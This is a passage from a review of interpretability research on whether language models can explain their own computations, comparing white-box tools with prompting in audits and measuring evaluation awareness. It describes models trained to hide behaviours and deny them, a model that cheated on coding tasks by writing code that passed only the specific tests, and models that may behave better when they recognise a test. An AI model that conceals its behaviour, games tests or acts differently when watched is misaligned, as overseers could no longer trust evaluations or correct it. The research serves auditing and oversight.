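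- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed a lookup-table feature for that pair of digits. This feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

Claude combined an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers had also traced the sum when it was posed in this conversational form and found the same features, so Claude had not switched methods.

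The explanation is partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the approximate path, and the researchers saw no sign of the carrying it describes. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, the explanation is either a reconstruction or a learned description, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

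The traced paths are only a partial account, but the researchers had causal evidence for the lookup feature. It was also active when Claude predicted the year of a journal volume, and replacing it there with a feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark study three other models and propose that they represent numbers on a helix and add them with a "clock" procedure, like the one in the small modular-addition network. The two accounts concern different models and may not conflict, but neither describes the schoolbook method.

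Claude's description of its own working is sometimes true. In one problem it had to find the square root of 0.64, and its features showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. In another it needed the cosine of a large number, which it cannot compute, and it worked backwards from the user's suggested answer to an intermediate value that would fit. Either transcript alone would have looked plausible, but when the researchers varied the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to match it only in the cosine problem.

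### Training models to describe their own internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models can learn to describe what happens inside them. They ran interpretability experiments on a target model and trained "explainer" models to state the results in words. The explainers learned to describe three things:

- Features: which inputs activate a given direction, such as "city names".
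- Patching outcomes: whether and how the output changes if, for example, an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces one in "Paris is the capital of".
- Input ablation: whether and how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes without a hint such as "Hint: A".

For patching and ablation, the correct explanation was what the target model did when the researchers ran the experiment. For features, it was a label from an automated method, so a high score meant agreement with another fallible description. In fact, the trained explainer's descriptions were slightly better than the labels at predicting where held-out features would activate. The descriptions also cover only what activates a feature, not what the model uses it for.

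The table shows how often explainers predicted the result for Qwen3-8B exactly, including the new answer if there was one.

| Explainer | Patching outcome | Effect of removing the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. After training, Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, a model's ability to use its own internals to explain itself in a way that another model can't.

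The results on features suggest that closely related models can share a model's advantage in explaining itself. A language model judged descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features, scoring the model's own descriptions 76.2 out of 100 and those from its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map from the target's activations to its own. In this task and in patching, the explainer received the relevant activation as part of its input, so much of the advantage seems to come from having activations in a similar format to the target's, as close relatives do.

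In the hint task the explainers received only text, so Qwen's 25-point lead there is better evidence of privileged access. However, Qwen could have achieved that lead by answering the question again while ignoring the hint. This would use its own computation and help predict behaviour, but it would not explain how the model reached its original answer. Training also changed the explainer while the target stayed fixed, so strictly speaking each explainer described an earlier version of itself.

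### When behaviour changes, do explanations follow?

If a model has merely memorised descriptions of its earlier version, they should go out of date when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this, mainly with Qwen3-8B and the hint task. They trained the model on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour:

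loss = error in explanations + λ × drift in answers from the original model

The penalty limited the drift but did not prevent it, so on some held-out questions the old and new behaviour needed different explanations. The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours conflicted, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time, even though every training label described the original.

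To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the changed model, and it scored only 78.5%. They also trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, which matched Qwen's own behaviour on just 53% of examples. The match between Qwen's explanations and its current behaviour fell to 69%, but the explanations still matched that behaviour more often than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's. Finally, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them, and its explanations were right 90.5% of the time.

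Together, these results are strong evidence that the model does more than repeat learned descriptions. However, it could still work out each explanation by answering the question again without the hint.

The effect reversed when the researchers removed the penalty and the answers drifted further. They suspect that coupling needs training labels that mostly agree with the model's current behaviour, and in one experiment the threshold was about 70% agreement. But raising the learning rate made behaviour drift far and widened the gap in favour of current behaviour, which contradicts this account.

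Guo and colleagues then looked for shared computation. They paired questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. At each layer and token position, they copied the activation from one question into the other and measured two shifts: in the model's answer, and in its explanation of whether the answer would change. They used the scale

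shift = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

where each term is a logit, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully reproduced the source's output. Positions where patching moved the answer also moved the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

This suggests that answers and explanations depend on some of the same activations. The unpenalised model used for comparison had also learned to produce explanations, so practice at the format can't account for the whole correlation. But an activation copied from another question carries that question's content, which affects both the answer and the explanation. Part of the correlation may come from this shared dependence on the question, with no further link between the decision and the explanation. A good control would be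 to patch in activations from a different question with the same answer and explanation, and measure how much both outputs still change.

A second gap is that the model needs its answer without the hint to explain the hint's effect, but the correlation above concerns its answer with the hint. When the researchers used the answer without the hint, the correlation appeared in only one patching direction. They have no explanation for the asymmetry, and this version of the test was noisier. Each model also learned only one narrow task. Guo and colleagues recommend verifying the causal link before treating a model's explanations as evidence about its decisions.

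### Translating activations into language

Researchers can also give a model's activations to a second model and ask that one about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a target model for this purpose. An activation oracle works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the target model on a prompt and records one or more activations v.
2. The researcher writes a question for the oracle, such as "Is this statement true?", preceded by one placeholder token for each activation.
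3. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each recorded activation to the one at its placeholder, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. The oracle writes an answer, as it would to an ordinary question.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's hidden instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones.

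An oracle may invent its answers, either by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from that, or by drawing on its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier system of the same type on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the system was right 64% of the time, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. With a second model, Ministral, the text alone gave better results (68% against 61%). When the system's knowledge differed from the target model's, the system often answered from its own.

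A fair test therefore needs information that is in neither the prompt nor the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on the biographies of invented people, then gave the targets only a name and asked the oracles for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. So some of the information came from the activations, but most answers were wrong, and the oracles, which had not learned to express uncertainty, often guessed. As with a probe, even a correct answer doesn't show that the target uses the information.

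Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the guessing to training questions whose answers were hard to recover from the activations. They wrote new questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two, giving the oracle activations from the first part and asking about the second. This and other changes raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still hallucinated frequently. On a task that involved finding a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Asking ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items. Agreement filters out random guesses, but not answers that consistently reflect the oracle's own beliefs.

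Natural language autoencoders are trained to explain activations without being given correct explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The hope is that the second model can rebuild the activation accurately only if the description is informative.

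An explanation that lets an autoencoder reconstruct a model's activations has to be informative, but it can still be false. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports on an autoencoder that was started from deliberately false descriptions of the text. After training, it recovered 68% of the variance in a small Qwen model's activations, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible as claims about the text. Only 7.6% of the normal one's statements were plausible. One likely reason both reconstructed the activations so well is that they quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for most of the reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes plausible but only 24% of those about details.

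Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description causally. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, but an activation built from a text about mice might push the model towards "mouse" whether or not the original description was right. Researchers should try the same edit on descriptions from places where there is no rhyme to plan.

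### The case for conversation

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for agentic interpretability, in which a model helps a person understand it over a conversation of several turns. The model infers what the person knows and uses this to decide what to explain next. They compare the model to a good teacher. Unlike a circuit diagram, which is the same for every reader, it can detect a misunderstanding, offer a new example or set a quiz.

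Kim and colleagues would judge success by whether the person can then predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. This is a sensible standard because an explanation can't meet it merely by sounding convincing. But they report no experiments, and they acknowledge that such conversations are hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of the method. They also accept that models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do, and that conversation may miss important behaviours, especially if a model is deceptive.

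Their most interesting proposal for mechanistic work is to talk to a model while altering its internals, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The model would describe what had changed, and researchers would compare its description with what they had done. The model could guess the expected reply if researchers told it which component they were altering, so they should withhold that information and include sham interventions that change nothing.

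### From hypothesis to evidence

A self-explanation is a hypothesis until someone tests it, but it can save researchers a lot of searching. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and autoencoder descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The faulty data was much stronger evidence for the explanation than the descriptions were.

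Researchers can test an explanation about inputs, such as "without the hint I would have answered B", by removing the hint. After doing this for many held-out questions, they know how often such explanations are wrong. They can then treat the model's explanations of similar questions as evidence about its behaviour without checking each one, but not yet as evidence about how the model reached its answers.

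For that, researchers need to change the computation and see whether the explanation changes with it:

1. Identify an internal variable that the explanation mentions, and confirm that editing it changes the model's answers.
2. Edit it during the original question, but keep the visible question and answer the same. Otherwise the model could infer a new explanation from the new answer.
3. Ask for the explanation, and check that it changes to fit the edited value.
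4. Repeat this with a matched control of the same size, and on new prompts.

In the addition example, researchers could replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, while leaving 36 + 59 = 95 in the transcript. If Claude still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, there would be no evidence that its explanation depended on the lookup. If it reported adding 9 and 9 only after this edit, its explanation would be drawing on the computation. That would justify trusting its explanations of similar sums about which ones digits it added, but not about the rest of the procedure.

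No study here has met all four conditions. Eftekharizadeh kept the visible answer fixed and used matched controls, but the models had not been trained to explain themselves, and most of the tests failed. Guo and colleagues did train their model and found that its answers and explanations changed together, but they did not control for the content of the question. Applying Eftekharizadeh's controls to Guo and colleagues' trained model would directly test whether its explanations draw on the computation that produces its answers.

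## How much does internal analysis add to what prompting already reveals?

If a model explained its answers accurately, researchers could learn a great deal just by asking it. The usual argument for internal analysis is that a model's explanations may be missing or false. Even when they are, internal analysis is worth the effort only if it reveals something careful prompting would miss.

### The elicitation confounder

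Suppose one auditor uses a sparse autoencoder to discover that a model secretly favours one country's interests, and another auditor, who only chats with the model, misses this. The autoencoder may have revealed something that no prompt could, or it may have led the first auditor to a good question that a more thorough auditor would have asked anyway.

White-box tools use a model's activations, gradients or weights, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. A white-box tool can look useful merely because the black-box method it is compared with was bad at elicitation, which means getting a model to show through its outputs what it knows or tends to do. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

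They also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let D be an auditor's questions and the model's answers, V any explanation the model gave, and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information, I, measures how much the tool's output reveals about the new answer to someone who already has the questions, answers, explanation and new input. The gain in accuracy can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore the tool. It also has an upper limit. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so the tool can improve accuracy only by changing the probabilities the predictor assigns to the answers. Pinsker's inequality limits the average size of that change in terms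 of I.

If the tool adds no information, the best predictor gains nothing from it. But the bound allows a gain of five percentage points even when the tool adds less than a hundredth of a bit. The bound also describes ideal predictors, whereas a real auditor may overlook a pattern in the answers that the tool makes obvious. A tool can therefore help in practice even if it adds no information.

### Predicting a hidden rule from ten answers

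To control what prompting could reveal, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or flagging policy violations. Each input stated ten facts, such as a car's colour and price, and each model learned a random decision tree that used one to four of these facts. For example, one tree returned "yes" when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

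A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions. Another third learned to give false reasons, which cited only facts that the real rule did not use. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

The auditor, a pair of OpenAI models, saw each tested model's answers to ten random inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule to fit them, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 more inputs. The plain baseline used the ten answers alone. In the prompting condition, the auditor also saw how the tested model continued each answer after the word "because". In the internal conditions, it saw the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs instead. The table shows how often the auditor correctly predicted the tested model's decisions.

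| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
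| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, with a search over decision trees as the auditor | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any internal method when the explanations were true (81.8% against 79.4% for the best internal method, each with a margin of error of about two points). When they were false, reading them was slightly worse than ignoring them, and the best internal method beat the plain baseline by 3.7 points.

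The two internal methods that helped are closely related. Gradient attribution estimates how sensitive the lead of "yes" over "no" is to the tokens that state each fact. Relevance patching refines this by changing the rules for tracing the output back through the layers. In the car models, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 55.5% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained 2.3%, while the fact's identity explained 46.8%, so the logit lens mostly reflected the content of the prompt, whether or not the model used it.

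The last row of the table complicates the case for internal methods. Zhong and colleagues also generated 200,000 candidate decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten answers, and took a vote among the rest. With false explanations, this search scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching, without using any internals. The language models had therefore not extracted all the information in the ten answers, and relevance patching may have helped partly by making up for weak reasoning.

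But the search had an unfair advantage. It was designed on the assumption that the rule was a decision tree of at most four levels over the listed facts, and it took its candidate thresholds from the test inputs. An auditor would not have this kind of information about an ordinary model. Relevance patching was also better at identifying which facts the rule used. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named facts, it reached 75.6% with false explanations, against 70.7% for the search and 64.2% for the baseline. The best test would be to add the relevance patching scores to the search and see whether it improved.

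Another limitation is that the auditors couldn't choose their ten inputs. A tester who changes one fact at a time and checks whether the answer changes measures directly what gradient attribution estimates. Zhong and colleagues used this kind of test, with 10,000 random values per fact, to determine which facts were relevant. So the internal methods mainly saved queries. Relevance patching led the baseline by about ten points when the auditor saw only three answers, and by less when it saw more. This is an advantage if queries are expensive or the behaviour is rare, but prompting could have found the same rules eventually.

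Trying to make better use of the same internals helped only slightly. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the auditor. The agent's changes gained one or two points over relevance patching, and it found no new source of useful internal information.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

In Pando, the auditor knows that the answer is a rule about ten listed facts, but auditors of real models often don't know what kind of behaviour they are looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour (example conversations, or documents describing the model as behaving that way) and two methods to train the model not to admit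 to it, which gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the guesses described the hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and about 35% of the time with three simple black-box tools that gave it other ways to draw text from the model. When a helper model wrote a wide variety of inputs for the same three tools, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The agent still had only black-box access, so the gain of up to 22 points came from better elicitation. None of the white-box tools, which included steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, did as well.

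One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found it in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with two of the improved black-box tools. Without that last result, the behaviour would have seemed detectable mainly through internal analysis.

How much white-box tools helped depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone.

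The black-box result varies just as much across models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, possibly because it draws out text in a similar format. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either type improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The overall lead of 58.0% over 35.5% therefore partly reflects which models the benchmark contains.

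Sheshadri and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes failed to use what a tool revealed. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty, for example, often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

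AuditBench tests each tool with only one, fairly small auditor model. A more capable auditor might get more from the same internal readings, though it would probably write better prompts too. AuditBench also did not test gradient attribution, the only kind of internal method that helped in Pando. Still, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little in both benchmarks.

Both benchmarks use behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are easier to find than those left by ordinary training. If so, the benchmarks may overestimate how well internal tools would work on behaviours that were not deliberately trained in.

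### Bias that a simple prompt misses

Internal tests have a clearer advantage when it is hard to express the relevant property in a prompt. An auditor can change "male" to "female" in a loan application, but a model may also respond to subtler signs of gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested four models that rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. For the internal test, they marked each applicant's gender as unknown and changed the activation h at one layer to

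h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

In this equation, v is a steering vector for gender, v̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, and ρ is the amount of gender signal already present in that direction. The equation removes this signal and adds an amount set by λ, which ranges from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the probability of a "bad" rating plotted against λ. A model whose ratings don't depend on gender would have a slope near zero.

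The usual black-box test compares the ratings of otherwise identical applications marked "female" and "male". The researchers later added a second black-box test, which replaced the marking with a first name used almost exclusively by women or by men. In the table, a negative score means female or more feminine applicants were rated as bad risks less often. All scores are in percentage points.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
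| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

An auditor who relied on stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama and misjudged its direction in Fin-Llama3, a version adapted for finance. Steering indicated a bias against men in both models, and prompts that used names instead of stated gender then revealed it in their outputs. A better black-box test could therefore find most of the bias that steering had indicated, but the steering result was still valuable because it gave the researchers a reason to look for a better test.

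The close match in size between the steering and name scores doesn't mean much. The steering score is a slope per unit of steering strength, which depends on how the researchers scaled the vector, while the name score is a difference between two groups. Their agreement in direction is more informative. Names may also carry information about age, ethnicity or class, and adding them changed the influence of other facts in the application more than steering did.

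The results on race are harder to interpret. Models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single quoted remark. In Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, steering towards "black" gave a score of 19.7 points towards conviction. Switching the remark from mainstream to African American English raised convictions by only 2.9 points. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for black defendants than for white ones. In all four models, steering pointed towards more convictions, while stating the defendant's race pointed towards fewer for black defendants.

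One possible explanation is that the models have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and steering bypasses this caution. Another is that the vector, which came from texts in the two dialects, also captures informal language. A second vector, built from texts about people's racial identity, shifted decisions in the same direction in every model, but by only 4.6 points in Saul-7B. The only black-box support for the internal finding was the small dialect effect in Saul-7B. The internal finding is evidence that these decisions are sensitive to the steering direction, but it doesn't establish that black defendants would fare worse in practice.

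Steering does not find bias on every task. On tasks about university admissions and medical questions, it gave low bias scores for most models, as the black-box tests did.

### When the model recognises a test

Internal measurements can also help check whether a prompting study is valid. If a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), prompting studies will overestimate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

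Holtzman and Tan write that one advantage of studying language models rather than people is that the models "do not suffer from observer effects". This is true in the sense that a model with fixed weights remembers nothing between separate runs, so asking it one question cannot affect its answer to the next. But the prompt may reveal to the model that it is being tested, and the model may respond to that. This probably matters little in studies of how models decode ciphers, but a great deal in studies of whether a model would deceive its users.

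For its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic combined behavioural tests with analyses of the model's internals. The company reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Searching transcripts only for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would therefore have missed some cases.

A more recent measurement concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model's system card describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of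 a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The post objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This gap is serious because a model that recognises a test in 43% of transcripts could change only trivial choices, or it could avoid serious misconduct in exactly those cases. The score also depends on a judge's interpretation of internal readings, so by itself it is evidence of association, not cause.

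Estimating the effect requires an intervention. Researchers would suppress the representation of "this is a test", run the same test prompts again, and calculate

effect = P(misconduct | awareness suppressed) − P(misconduct | matched control edit)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally, in 2.5% after a control edit of the same size, and in 5% after its unspoken awareness is suppressed. Suppression would then add 2.5 percentage points relative to the control edit, and the ordinary test would have missed more than half of the misconduct. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic used this approach on an earlier Mythos model, looking for unspoken awareness in the activations and then studying whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

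Prompting alone can answer part of the question of whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Researchers can make a test more realistic and see whether the model behaves differently. But if the behaviour stays the same, either awareness makes no difference or the model recognised both versions as tests. The model's output may not show which is true, so researchers need some internal measurement to tell these cases apart. This is the strongest example so far of internal analysis adding something that would be hard to get from better prompts.

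The measurement can also miss cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Outside researchers can't examine the internals of most widely used models. At best, the developers provide the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Researchers often study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

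Their main test used yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question they calculated the log-odds of "yes":

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

where z is the model's final vector after normalisation, and u_yes and u_no are the output weights for the two answers. The two probabilities are enough to calculate ℓ, so even a closed model reveals how far its final vector points in one particular direction.

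They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, Δℓ, which shows how much the answer depended on that sentence. With S as the open surrogate and T as the target, they defined

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

where r² is the squared correlation. The median prediction fidelity across pairs of models was 0.718, and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the prompt.

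However, the comparison exaggerates the gap. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no", and this alone produces a strong correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", prediction fidelity was 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428. The two were about equal among "no" questions, and attribution fidelity was higher among questions that both models answered correctly.

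Similarity between models' internals poorly predicted whether an explanation would transfer from one model to another. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in which sentences affected another model's answer (0.002). Removing a sentence moved the final vectors of two open models by similar amounts, but the movements' alignment with the "yes" direction was much less similar between the models (0.201). Chlenski and colleagues therefore found that the black-box measurements were better evidence about causes than the white-box ones. They did not test activation patching or steering, which might transfer better than attention does.

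A surrogate can still be useful for some questions. Qwen2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the sentence with the most influence on Qwen's answer also had the most influence on GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and picking one by word overlap would match 63% of the time. In the other two-thirds of questions, Qwen's rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when the two models would agree, so a researcher would have to check how concentrated the evidence was.

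To check a surrogate's attribution fidelity, researchers have to remove sentences from the target model's own prompts, which already shows them which sentences matter to the target on those prompts. The surrogate can save queries on further prompts, but its main attraction is that researchers can examine its internals. Agreement about which sentences matter doesn't validate using those internals to explain the target, because two models can depend on the same sentence and process it differently. For example, small networks that give the same answers to every sum can use either the "clock" or the "pizza" procedure.

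The check is also unavailable for many current models. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their developers provide no token probabilities. Researchers can only compare the written answers of such models. They could find a mechanism in several open models, identify an unusual error that it should cause and rival mechanisms should not, and test a closed model for that error. If the closed model makes the error, that is evidence for a similar mechanism, though weaker evidence than an intervention on the model itself would give. If it does not, the open models' mechanism is probably the wrong explanation for the closed model's behaviour.

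## What counts as a sufficient explanation of a behaviour?

If researchers switch off everything in a model except a few dozen components and the model still gives its usual answer, those components are causally sufficient for the answer. An account is sufficient as an explanation if it answers the question somebody asked about the behaviour. Often only one of these conditions is met. A whole model is causally sufficient for everything it does, but pointing to the whole model explains nothing. A teacher who asks why GPT-4 decoded rot-13 messages better than rot-12 ones may be satisfied to learn that rot-13 is far more common online, even though that answer names no components.

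### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard tests of a circuit come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the task of adding "Mary" to a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out three main steps:

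1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on its position.
2. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence.
3. A third group, the name movers, copy the name that still receives attention to the output.

Their score, F, is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over many such sentences. To run the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit with a set of components K switched off. The three tests are:

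- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit scores about the same as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K inside the circuit, so the two still score alike after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so v makes a difference at least some of the time.

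An example adapted from Wang and colleagues shows how a circuit can pass one test and fail another. A model has two separate chains, A and B, each made of two components. It scores 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. A fifth component, z, does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain A | Yes (4, like the model) | No (without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 4) | Yes (losing either part takes 4 to 0) |
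| Chains A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes (with B off, losing either part of A takes 4 to 0, and vice versa) |
| The whole model | Yes | Yes | No (losing z never matters) |

Chain A is causally sufficient, but it is not the whole mechanism, so disabling it would not stop the behaviour.

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight backup heads to the circuit. The final circuit achieved 87% of the model's score of 3.56, and every head in it passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. In the completeness test, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's when the researchers switched off random sets of heads or whole groups with the same role. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to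 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the model's score.

A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it did clearly worse on the easier completeness tests. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would therefore have preferred the less complete circuit.

The circuit is sufficient only when much of the rest of the model is also running. The researchers left every MLP on, and the model could not do the task when they switched off all the MLPs after the first layer.

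### When many explanations pass

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine a single value for it. If we can only ever learn that x + y = 10, then x is not identifiable. Similarly, an explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to say which logic gates the network uses and which neurons act as each gate. They searched in two ways:

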